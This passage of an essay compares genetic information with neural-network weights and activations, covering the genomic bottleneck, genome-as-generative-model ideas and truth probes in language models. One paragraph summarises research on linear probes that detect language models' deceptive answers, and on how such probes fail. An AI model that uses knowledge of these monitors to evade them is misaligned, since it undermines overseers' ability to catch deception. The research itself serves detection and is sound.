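If we set a triplet to each of its 64 values equally often, the choice gives 4.22 bits of control over the outcome. The amount of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, gives none. The cell needs the enzyme to make a protein, but changing the amount affects how fast the cell makes the protein, not the order of its amino acids. In animals and plants, some other proteins can affect the order by cutting different pieces out of the RNA and joining the rest, so that one gene yields several products. If such a protein determines whether a certain piece stays in, it gives at most 1 bit of control over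 the sequence. Signals from outside the cell can activate these proteins, so the environment can also contribute information in Crick's sense.

The figures depend on how often each value of the cause occurs. Nearly all the cells in one body have the same DNA, so with the actual frequencies in that body, the triplet gives 0 bits, while the cutting protein may still give 1. Stotz and Griffiths say that using equal frequencies measures how much control a cause could have, while using actual frequencies measures how much of the observed variation it explains. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves no single answer to how much information a gene holds. Their measure also cannot represent error. It can describe how thalidomide changed the effects of limb genes, but not that the drug stopped the genes from doing what they were supposed to do.

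### Two questions for any claimed code

None of these accounts secures all four features on Stegmann's list, and some give up one of them on purpose. In the interview with Closer To Truth, Godfrey-Smith suggests a more modest approach, which is to put two questions to each biological process. Is there a process like reading? And is there a structure like an alphabet? The answers vary across the examples:

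| Case | A process like reading? | A structure like an alphabet? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and amino acids | Yes, by ribosomes and tRNAs | Yes, four bases in ordered triplets |
| Tree rings and past weather | No, the tree does not use them | No |
| The hormone prolactin and milk | Yes, by receptors in the breast | No, only its level varies |
| DNA and the shape of a limb | No reader at that level | Bases, but no rule from bases to parts of a limb |

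A process counts as reading only if the system has an identifiable part whose function is to respond to what is read. An alphabet requires a limited set of elements whose order matters. The hormone prolactin meets only the requirement for reading, so calling it a signal is reasonable but calling it a code is misleading.

Taken literally, the two questions are a slightly too lenient test for a code. The imaginary protein genes pass, because they have an alphabet of twenty amino acids and the connector molecules go through it in order. But Godfrey-Smith denies that these genes contain a code, because each amino acid only leads to another of its own kind. Godfrey-Smith's fuller description of the genetic code also requires a regular rule that leads from one kind of element to a different kind.

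## Comparing trained weights with a genome

No rule maps DNA bases to the parts of a limb, so anyone who holds that a genome specifies a body has to explain how it does so without such a rule. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) suggest in *The Genomic Code* that a genome works like a trained neural network. Some writers on AI make the reverse comparison and call a model's weights its DNA.

### The genome as a generative model

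Mitchell and Cheney, a geneticist and a computer scientist, start with the metaphors they want to replace, such as the genome as a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no stretch of DNA corresponds to an elbow. A blueprint also doesn't show how to construct the building, and it leaves little room for chance, whereas genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions still turn out differently.

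Calling the genome a program describes an embryo's development as a series of steps, but doesn't explain why those steps are regular. The phrase "genetic program" also suggests an ordered list of explicit instructions, which the genome does not contain. A recipe is a closer comparison, because a baker can rely on chemistry that the recipe never mentions, and no two cakes come out the same. Mitchell and Cheney argue that this comparison is too vague to yield a mechanism or a mathematical model.

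They compare the genome instead with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples of some kind of thing. Their main case is the variational autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder passes an image, say of a horse, through layers with fewer and fewer units. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from the few numbers in the narrowest layer, the latent variables. For each latent variable, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ. The network then draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian distribution and passes z = μ + σε to the decoder. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to minimise

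reconstruction error + β D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the distribution that the encoder gives for image x, p is a fixed standard Gaussian, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, counts the bits needed for z. With μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.1, a latent variable takes about 3.6 bits. Widening σ to 0.5 reduces this to 1.5 bits but makes the rebuilt image less exact. Since few bits get through, the network cannot pass on every pixel and has to learn what horses generally look like. After training, the decoder can turn random values of z into pictures of new horses.

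In the proposed analogy, evolution is the encoder. Over many generations, selection compresses information about which forms survive and stores it in the genome. Development then decodes it into a new animal. Many genes make proteins that bind to DNA near other genes and raise or lower their activity. Mitchell and Cheney treat genes as the nodes of a network and the binding strengths of these proteins as its weights.

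Breeders can change one trait at a time, although most genetic variants affect several. One proposed explanation is that a combination of variants can change one trait while their effects on another cancel out. Suppose two variants have effects v₁ and v₂, and that milk yield depends on v₁ + v₂ and leg length on v₁ − v₂. Breeding that increases both effects equally then raises milk yield and leaves leg length unchanged. Similarly, a user of an image generator can make a face older without removing its glasses.

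The analogy could compare the genome with a network's activations or with its weights. The latent variables of an autoencoder are activations, which differ from one horse picture to the next, while the decoder's weights hold what the pictures have in common. Mitchell and Cheney identify the latent variables with the bases of DNA but also describe the genome as a network with weights. They allow that one could call the genome and the fertilised egg together the generative model, with the genome as the compressed representation. The genome would then correspond to the latent variables passed to a decoder, not to trained weights.

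A genome can be compared to an autoencoder without being one. The two acquire their models in different ways, and randomness enters at different points. An autoencoder samples its latent variables, whereas in an embryo the noise comes from the molecules that do the decoding.

In Thoughtforms Life's recorded *Discussion w/ Kevin Mitchell, Nick Cheney, & Ben Hartl*, Mitchell expected critics to say that he and Cheney had just compared the genome to the latest technology, as people once compared brains to clocks, and Cheney had already received mild comments like this. Detailed published criticism is hard to find. Papers such as *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion-Model Evolutionary Strategy* have adopted the idea, but that doesn't test it. The main facts that the analogy explains, such as the breeding results, were already known, so it still needs a prediction that the older metaphors would get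 wrong.

### DNA or synapses?

People often compare weights to DNA to argue that it is unfair to contrast a language model with a child, who learns to speak from far less text. The contrast is unfair if training corresponds to evolution, because the child's brain already reflects the experience of countless ancestors. Sloan (2025), in *How the universe stores information*, compares weights to DNA for another reason, that one gene or one weight can do many different things in different contexts.

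Other writers compare weights to synapses, the connections between neurons. Artificial networks take their name from this comparison, and it fits the way a network computes, since a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. The two comparisons lead to different expectations:

| | If weights are like DNA | If weights are like synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Training corresponds to | Evolution | Learning within one lifetime |
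| Personal experience corresponds to | The current prompt or conversation | The training data |
| Fixed weights after training are | Normal, since animals do not rewrite their genes as they learn | A handicap, since the model cannot form lasting memories |
| Compared with what they specify, weights should be | Much smaller | About the same size, since they are the wiring |

Size counts against comparing trained weights with DNA. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Its activations for a full-length prompt, counting one list of numbers per token at each of its twelve layers, come to about 150 million bits. Unlike a genome, the weights do not unfold into a larger structure.

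The comparison with synapses fits poorly at the start of training. A network with random weights can do nothing useful, whereas a colt walks within hours of birth. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador also mentions a network trained on more than 10 million questions with answers. To get as many answers, a child would need one every three seconds, day and night, for a year.

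Zador concludes that training a network plays the role of both evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". This seems right, and it means that neither column of the table can be correct throughout. Comparing a model's training data with the few years of speech a child hears leaves out what evolution contributed, but comparing it with the whole of evolution includes too much, most of which had nothing to do with language.

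### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution and learning differ in how much information they can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four, so it can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or 750 megabytes. Zador sets this against a brain of 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take

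10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if every base described the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The small worm *C. elegans* doesn't have it. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs 302², or about 91,000, bits at one bit per entry, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore contain rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. These rules can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example of telling a system to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game, which is the task AlphaZero was given.

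The estimate for the brain is like a model's file size, because it assumes a code that treats all possible wirings as equally likely. *Constructive connectomics* objects that this considers too many wirings and so overestimates the information needed. The objection is sound, but the main point still holds, since the genome cannot list the connections one by one. The objection does weaken the further argument that nearly everything a person knows must come from experience because so little fits into the genome. Short rules or chance could produce much of the detail in the wiring.

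### Networks that generate networks

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a small "genome" can specify a working network. Every unit in a large network has a binary label. The genome is a much smaller network that takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight between them, so running it on every pair generates all the large network's weights.

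To find a good small network, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the small network's approximations as the large network's new starting weights and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits. The table shows how well the generated networks did before any further training. Random weights would score 10%.

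| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Compression | Generated network | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced the score to 10%, so the small network had captured more than the overall distribution of weight values. A network for the video game BeamRider still played almost perfectly from the start after roughly 3,500-fold compression.

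These figures compare numbers of parameters, not bits, and they are far below the brain's factor of 600,000. The procedure searches for weights that work well and are easy to generate, so it shows that such weights exist, not that one can compress an ordinary trained network this far.

Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compression would keep what is generally useful, but the results were mixed. Generated networks performed better at the start but then learned no faster. Starting weights generated for recognising digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. But when the researchers reused only the first layer of the photograph network and trained on house numbers, the network with the generated layer reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the layer. A simulated cheetah, with only 4.9-fold compression, ran normally from the start,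 whereas ordinary training often led it to tumble or slide on its back.

The method differs from evolution in one important way, as they acknowledge. What the large network learns feeds back into the small one, as if parents passed acquired skills to their children through their genes. The model also generates exactly one network from each genome. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), one genome can specify a range of possible wirings.

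*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that generates only the connections between the modules of a larger one. The larger network had to report whether the last n binary digits contained an odd number of ones, for every n up to 40. With 39 modules of 80 neurons each, direct training has to set 38 × 80², or about 243,000, of these connections. The number of trained parameters in the small network hardly grew as the task got longer. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones.

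In all these experiments, the small network's weights serve as the genome and the large network's weights serve as the synapses. An ordinary language model has only one set of weights and no bottleneck between the two roles. Zador notes that there is also no bottleneck when developers start a new network from an old one's weights, since they usually pass on most or all of them.

### Letters, codes, decoders and copies

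DNA consists of four discrete letters, while weights are continuous numbers. This matters little for storage, because computers also store weights in discrete steps. Language models usually still work well with 4 bits per weight, which allows sixteen values, as many as a pair of bases. The difference matters more for learning, because gradient descent can move a weight a tiny distance in a direction it has calculated, but a base can only change into one of three others. The effect of such a change may still be slight, for instance if a protein then binds a little less tightly.

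In the genetic code, the triplet CCC specifies proline whatever its neighbours are, and a network has no equivalent. Weights do pass Godfrey-Smith's two tests for a code, since the running program reads them in order and 16-bit numbers are a limited set of elements. But no table gives the meaning of a weight of 0.75, because its effect depends on the weights around it. Weights are more like the control of genes. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, the genes for digesting lactose become active only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Weights therefore resemble what the genome does beyond the genetic code, and biologists disagree most about whether to call that part coding.

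Genomes and trained weights also differ in how they are decoded. Proteins in the egg start reading the genome, and the cell then makes new proteins that change which genes it and its descendants can read. Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo therefore repeatedly builds its own decoders, and they suggest that the succession of cell types is a little like the layers of a network. A language model's layers are in place before it receives a prompt, and the same program runs them for every token. People wrote that program, whereas the ribosomes that read a genome are specified by the genome itself.

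Inheritance is the weakest point of the comparison. An animal receives a nearly exact copy of its parents' DNA, while a new model typically starts from random weights and learns from data. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* nevertheless both treat gradient descent as a form of selection. But the first also notes that a gradient in a new direction affects the entire network, whereas a mutation usually changes one place in the genome.

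### Parity for networks

Griffiths and Gray's parity argument is that, in Shannon's sense, many factors besides genes carry information about traits. The argument applies to networks with little change, because a model's output depends on its architecture, prompt and tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbered tokens and back) as well as its weights.

When the toy network receives a = 1 and b = 0, h is 2 and the output is 1. The output becomes 0 if we change a to 0, change the h-to-output weight from 1 to 0, or swap a and b while leaving the weights alone. The swap is roughly what happens if someone scrambles a tokenizer. Making any one of these changes half the time gives 1 bit of control over the output, so the measure doesn't distinguish the weight from the other two.

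As with genes, it does not follow that every factor contributes equally. When Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter*, for example, nearly all of the information came from the weights. GPT-2's tokenizer numbers 50,257 tokens. Specifying their order takes about 712,000 bits, and the wrong order would turn every answer into nonsense, but the order contains almost no information about the world. Training with a different numbering would have produced an equally good model, as long as the numbering stayed the same throughout.

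Whether weights have a special role also depends on which cases are compared. All users of one released model get the same weights, so differences between its answers come from the prompts and from random sampling. When models share an architecture and tokenizer but were trained on different data, the differences come from the weights. This second comparison is the relevant one for asking where a model stores what it learned from its data. It gives weights a special role that Shannon information alone does not, though it does not make them the sole cause of what the model writes.

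### Inheriting and mutating weights

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) describes tiny models whose weights serve as a genome, so part of the comparison is literal for them. The ancestor was a transformer with 10,761 weights, trained once to produce a particular text of 2,030 bytes. Most of this text is a program that loads the weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as a child. The rest is rules for a game in which a player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones.

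In each generation, a surrounding system prompts every model, runs the program it writes and scores its rules on 80 rounds of the game. Models with better rules are more likely to have children. A child inherits its parent's weights but must write its own text. If a model miswrites a letter by chance, the error can affect how it copies its weights, but the child does not inherit the error itself. The text thus corresponds to an organism's body, and only mutations in the weights pass to later generations.

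Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average, and at the lowest, about one child in thirty differed at all. The ancestor's rules handled half the rounds correctly. Among models that could still reproduce, the share handled correctly rose to between 57% and 60% on average and then stalled. Harmful mutations accumulated, and at the highest rate most populations died out. The copying program takes up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes, so a mutation that changed the text usually damaged the program.

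Twelve populations survived at that rate because they stopped evolving. In each, a mutation had led the models to write the two characters "#0" in the line that alters the weights. Python ignores whatever follows a "#" on a line, so these models made perfect copies of themselves. This gave them an advantage because none of their children carried a fatal mutation. Natural selection and chemistry never make copying perfect in organisms, but a computer routinely copies files without error. When Hintze prevented exact copies from having children, all 80 further populations died out.

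A different arrangement, in which the inherited genome was a text, worked much better. Each generation trained a new model on the text from random weights, so training corresponded to development and the weights were part of the body. One such lineage found perfect rules for the block game in 107 steps. Its program made most of its changes to the rules and few to the copying code.

Mitchell and Cheney expect a genome that works like a network to tolerate mutations and evolve easily, and they attribute both qualities to compression. Hintze's ancestor had more than five weights for every byte of the one text it had memorised, so it could store the text without compressing it. The stalled populations therefore don't necessarily count against Mitchell and Cheney's view.

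## Literal description, analogy or shorthand

The word "encodes" is harder to classify than an obvious comparison, such as calling a model's weights its DNA. A researcher who writes that layer 12 encodes grammatical number may be stating a literal fact, using a helpful fiction or repeating a misleading metaphor. Each view has defenders in biology or neuroscience, where scientists have argued about "codes" and "signals" for decades.

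### Encoding as statistical dependence

On the literal view, the sentence means that the activations of layer 12 depend statistically on whether the subject is singular or plural. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, accept this sense of "encode" for the brain. They argue that one variable can encode another by carrying Shannon information about it, even if neither is part of an algorithm. The view suits networks better than brains because researchers can record every activation in a network, choose the inputs and repeat a run exactly.

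*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* makes such statements more precise with three ratios. Let r be the internal response, s the feature of interest and n some other feature. Then

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s),

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r),

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s).

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. In the toy network, *h* = 2*a* + *b* has a sensitivity of 1 to *a*, because it determines *a* completely. Its specificity to *a* is ½, because one of its two bits is about *b*, and its invariance to *b* is 0. The output's sensitivity and specificity to *a* are both 1.

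The results depend on which other features the researcher includes. Suppose someone looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. With a variety that can be green when ripe, the researcher can compare apples of the same colour, and the apparent information about ripeness disappears. A fourth property, functionality, concerns whether later processes use the response. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that John Krakauer and William Ramsey think this approach overstates how much neural representations help to explain and predict.

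The literal view makes some claims true that nobody wants to make. Certain heart cells fire faster when a person runs, so on this view they encode running speed. The neuroscientists Schultz and Gava reject this example as an unreasonable use of coding analysis, but if encoding is only statistical dependence, it is hard to say why. Networks have the same problem, since unit g encodes c although nothing uses it. A reader who assumes that "encodes" implies use will wrongly conclude that the network uses this information.

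### A useful fiction

Levy (2011), in *Information in Biology*, defends a second view, that no molecule literally informs or directs anything, but that talking as if molecules do helps biologists reason about real causes. For example, biologists say that insulin informs muscle cells that blood glucose is high and directs them to break down more of it.

The idea comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. If children pretend that tree stumps are bears and one shouts that there is a huge bear, another can infer from the rules of the game that there is a large stump. In the same way, calling insulin a signal draws attention to causal facts. The influence runs from the pancreas to the muscle, a change at one end corresponds to a change at the other, and the molecule stays much the same as it travels between them.

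Biologists choose whether to use the fiction. They could describe digestion as food signalling to the gut, but they don't. But once they describe glucose control as communication, the facts determine the roles, and it would be wrong to call the adrenal gland the sender. Other questions have no correct answer, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of whether the hormone prolactin reports a pregnancy or instructs the breasts to make milk.

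Levy prefers this account to teleosemantics because biologists talk about signals to explain, stage by stage, how a mechanism works now, whereas a history of selection explains why the mechanism exists. Levy also warns against taking the fiction too seriously. The usefulness of the metaphor is no evidence for the "codical domain" that the biologist G. C. Williams described alongside the material one.

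The view fits some common descriptions of networks well. Researchers often say that an attention head reads information from one token and writes it to another. In the toy network, we can call a the sender, h the signal and the output unit the receiver. It would then be wrong to say that c sends the output a message through g, because the weight from g to the output is zero. But Levy turns to fiction partly because no literal reading of biologists' language seems to work, whereas descriptions of networks can often be read literally. Statements about usable information are one example. Levy also sets aside computational neuroscience, where information theory has a larger role.

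Sterner (2014), in *The Practical Value of Biological Information for Research*, objects that this approach uses a conceptual argument to rule out meaning in cells, when biologists could investigate whether it exists. Sterner suggests collecting cases that pass tests any meaningful signal would have to pass, such as whether different signals cause different responses, and then comparing theories of meaning on those cases. This advice suits networks, where such tests are fairly easy to run, and it leaves open whether a particular state has content rather than assuming that all talk of content is a fiction.

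### A code needs a reader

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the metaphor of coding often misleads, for three main reasons. First, when experimenters say that a neuron encodes a property of a stimulus, the correspondence depends on details of the experiment that are not reflected in the neuron's activity. Second, only someone who already knows what a code's elements refer to can learn from it, and a brain has no independent access to the things outside it. Third, coding suggests a chain of steps from stimulus to behaviour, whereas the brain and its surroundings act on each other continuously.

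The journal published 27 commentaries, and Brette (2019) replied to them in *Neural coding*. The central argument is that if a brain state is an encoding, something must read it, and one then has to explain how that reader understands what it reads. Appealing to another internal code only repeats the problem. De Wit and colleagues had proposed asking what the brain could decode from its own activity, instead of what an experimenter could. Brette answers that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, whereas the brain never converts its activity back into, for example, the angle of a line on a screen.

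Barack and Jaegle defend explanations that divide the brain into parts with simpler functions. The simplest parts need no psychological description, so the regress can end with a reader that does not have to understand anything. They also argue that a system can be circular overall even if the relations between pairs of its parts are one-way. Brette replies with the example of three gears. Any two of them can turn together, but all three lock if each touches the other two. Studying the pairs in isolation would not reveal this.

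Another commentator, Garson, argues that the physiologist Edgar Adrian needed the coding metaphor in the early twentieth century to ask how nerve impulses relate to stimuli. Brette points out that meteorologists study how air pressure relates to rain without calling either a code for the other. But he accepts the metaphor for some problems of communication. The optic nerve, for instance, is a bottleneck through which signals pass mostly in one direction, so it makes sense to ask about noise and redundancy there.

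A language model resembles the optic nerve in this respect. While it processes a token, each layer passes its results forward to later layers. These are a definite reader that only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, so the regress stops there. This one-way picture fits less well when the model's output returns as input, or when an agent's actions change what it receives next. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argue that coding is an insufficient guide for building systems that pursue goals in a changing environment. According to Brette, they find that studying control, optimisation and learning has taught AI researchers more than coding has.

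Two of Brette's criticisms still apply to networks. First, "decoding" describes what a probe does, not what the next layer does. BERT's later layers only have to make "go" more likely than "goes", which doesn't require turning activations back into the label "plural". Second, a correspondence that a probe finds in an experiment may not hold for inputs the experiment left out.

### How researchers use "represent"

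Surveys of scientists suggest the uncertainty is widespread. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers about imaginary recordings of brain activity. In one experiment, a brain area responded either only to faces or to both faces and houses. In another, some participants also learned that a wider network used the response. In a further case, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, to test whether participants would call this an error.

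Participants rated how far they agreed that the activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it or responded to it, among other descriptions. The disciplines differed little. Participants were unsure which activity involved representations, and they preferred causal descriptions such as "responds to". Favela and Machery consider reforming or abandoning the concept of representation. In a commentary on their paper, Richmond (2023) calls their conclusion premature and questions their assumption about what concepts do in science. A concept may help researchers form hypotheses even if it does not sort brain activity neatly into two classes.

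In a review of the neuroscience literature, Baker, Lansdell and Kording distinguish three uses of "representation". As Penn Today summarises them, a mouse's neural activity may correlate with a predator's presence, may also cause the mouse to run away, and may also exist because running away keeps mice alive. A researcher who uses the word after showing only the correlation can easily lead readers to believe the other two claims.

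Brette gives an example from research on hearing. Certain neurons in the brainstem fire at a rate that varies with the difference in loudness between the two ears. For decades, the standard view was that they encode this difference and that the brain uses it to locate sounds. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells. The cells that send signals to other areas fire only briefly, and earlier experiments had missed them. Brette attributes the mistake to thinking in terms of coding, though such brief responses would have been easy to miss anyway. Still, anyone who had specified which neurons use the signal would have had a reason to check that the recorded cells were connected to them.

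### Probes for truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published a paper called *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a small network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and tested it on topics left out of its training. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one for each answer, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. The probe minimises the average of

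(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe for setting both to one half. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on factual statements with "not" added. A probe for truth should handle "Paris is not in Japan" as well as "Paris is in France", but probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and the method without labels did not generalise reliably either. Levinstein and Herrmann also gave a conceptual reason to expect such failures. In most collections of statements, the true ones are also the ones that people commonly believe or that are likely to appear in text, so a probe can score well by detecting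 one of those properties rather than truth.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure with negation. They found that two directions in the activations matter. One follows truth, while the other follows truth for affirmative statements and its opposite for negated ones. In a made-up example with two activations, the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 if the statement without "not" is true and −2 otherwise.

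| Statement | Activations | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1, −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1, −2 | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1, 2 | 6 | −2 |

The probe's weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones, and a positive score means "true". When trained only on affirmative statements, the probe has weights of 2 and 4 and gets every negated statement wrong. It relies mostly on the second activation, which depends on whether Paris and the country match, whatever the sentence asserts. This is the same problem as in the red apples example. When trained on both kinds of statement, the probe has weights of 2 and 0 and gets all four statements right. Bürger and colleagues reached 94%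 accuracy on factual statements with a classifier that uses both directions.

Another weakness of the method without labels is that its formula reaches zero for any property that exactly one statement in each pair has, not just truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the texts, the probe could end up predicting her opinion instead of the correct answer.

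Other work supports a stronger claim about simple statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, moved a model's activations along a direction that separated true statements from false ones, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes to detect deceptive answers. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence, and a probe that detects deception does not necessarily detect truth. Experiments by Tiwari and colleagues (2026) also showed that a truth probe can be a poor indicator of what information the model uses.

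Later work has largely fixed probes' failure to handle negation in simple factual statements. It has not shown that a probe detects a model's beliefs, because a belief would also have to guide the model's answers in many other situations.

### How to word a claim

Most of these misunderstandings come from details that a short sentence leaves out. A researcher can supply them by answering six questions:

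1. **Carrier.** Which weights or activations carry the information, in which model, and at which layer and token?
2. **Variable.** What is the information about, and which similar properties did the test vary separately?
3. **Inputs.** From which collection of inputs did the result come?
4. **Reader.** Who or what extracts the information, and with what help?
5. **Use.** What happens to the output when someone changes the carrier?
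6. **Error.** What would it mean for the carrier to be wrong, and what sets that standard?

A researcher who can't answer the question about use can still write "is decodable from", but one who can't answer the question about error should avoid "represents" in the sense that allows mistakes. The table applies the questions to four common sentences, whose claims range from a basic measurement to the most that good evidence could support.

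| Sentence | Weakest wording | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Layer 12 encodes truth" | A linear probe on layer 12 separates true from false statements in this test set, with this accuracy. | Layer 12 has a direction that separates true from false statements across topics, negation and common misconceptions, and moving activations along it changes which statements the model treats as true. |
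| "The weights store 3.6 bits per parameter" | After training on random tokens, these small transformers shortened the description of those tokens by up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. | Transformers of this kind and size can memorise at least about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter. |
| "The model contains this book" | Given 50 tokens from certain passages of the book, the model assigns the exact next 50 a probability of at least 0.1%. | A standard program can reconstruct a near-exact copy of the book from the weights, given only its opening words and minor formatting help. |
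| "The model knows that p" | The model usually answers this set of questions as if p were true. | p is true, the model relies on it across different wordings and tasks, and an internal state that carries p drives those answers for reasons connected with its truth. |

For truth, the hardest question is which variable the model's state stands for. Suppose a model treats a popular myth as true. The state in layer 12 is then wrong about the myth if it stands for truth, but right if it stands for common belief. A test set without myths cannot distinguish the two. Marks and Tegmark's experiments support the part of the strongest wording about moving activations, for the models and statements they tested. Asserting the full wording about a particular layer requires running the remaining tests there.

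The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures how much a model can hold, but "store" makes it sound like the amount it does hold. A model trained on little data may hold far less. Morris and colleagues calculated the saving in bits from the model's own predictions, so the reader in this case is the model itself. The question about error hardly arises, because random tokens are not about anything, although the model can still predict them badly.

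For books, the accuracy of each wording depends mostly on what is needed to read the text out of the model. The strongest wording is accurate for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Llama 3.1 70B, where six tokens and a short program were enough. For *Sandman Slim* and the same model, even the weakest wording applies to only a small fraction of the text. Error is simple to define because anyone with the book can compare it with the model's output.

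"Knows" has the strictest requirements. Baker and colleagues allow that a state that can be true or false, in a format the system could use, partially supports the claim that an animal knows something. They add that philosophers generally also require the belief to be justified or to come from the agent's intellectual virtues. The phrase "for reasons connected with its truth" roughly stands in for this requirement and excludes a network whose random weights happen to produce the right answer.

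*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the edit worked in only one direction, so the model did not meet the coherence requirement. It satisfied the weakest wording for "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but not the strongest, because the claim is false and the model was inconsistent about it. The models of O'Neill and colleagues that failed every question about an invented fact did not satisfy even the weakest wording, although their weights still held a trace of the fact.
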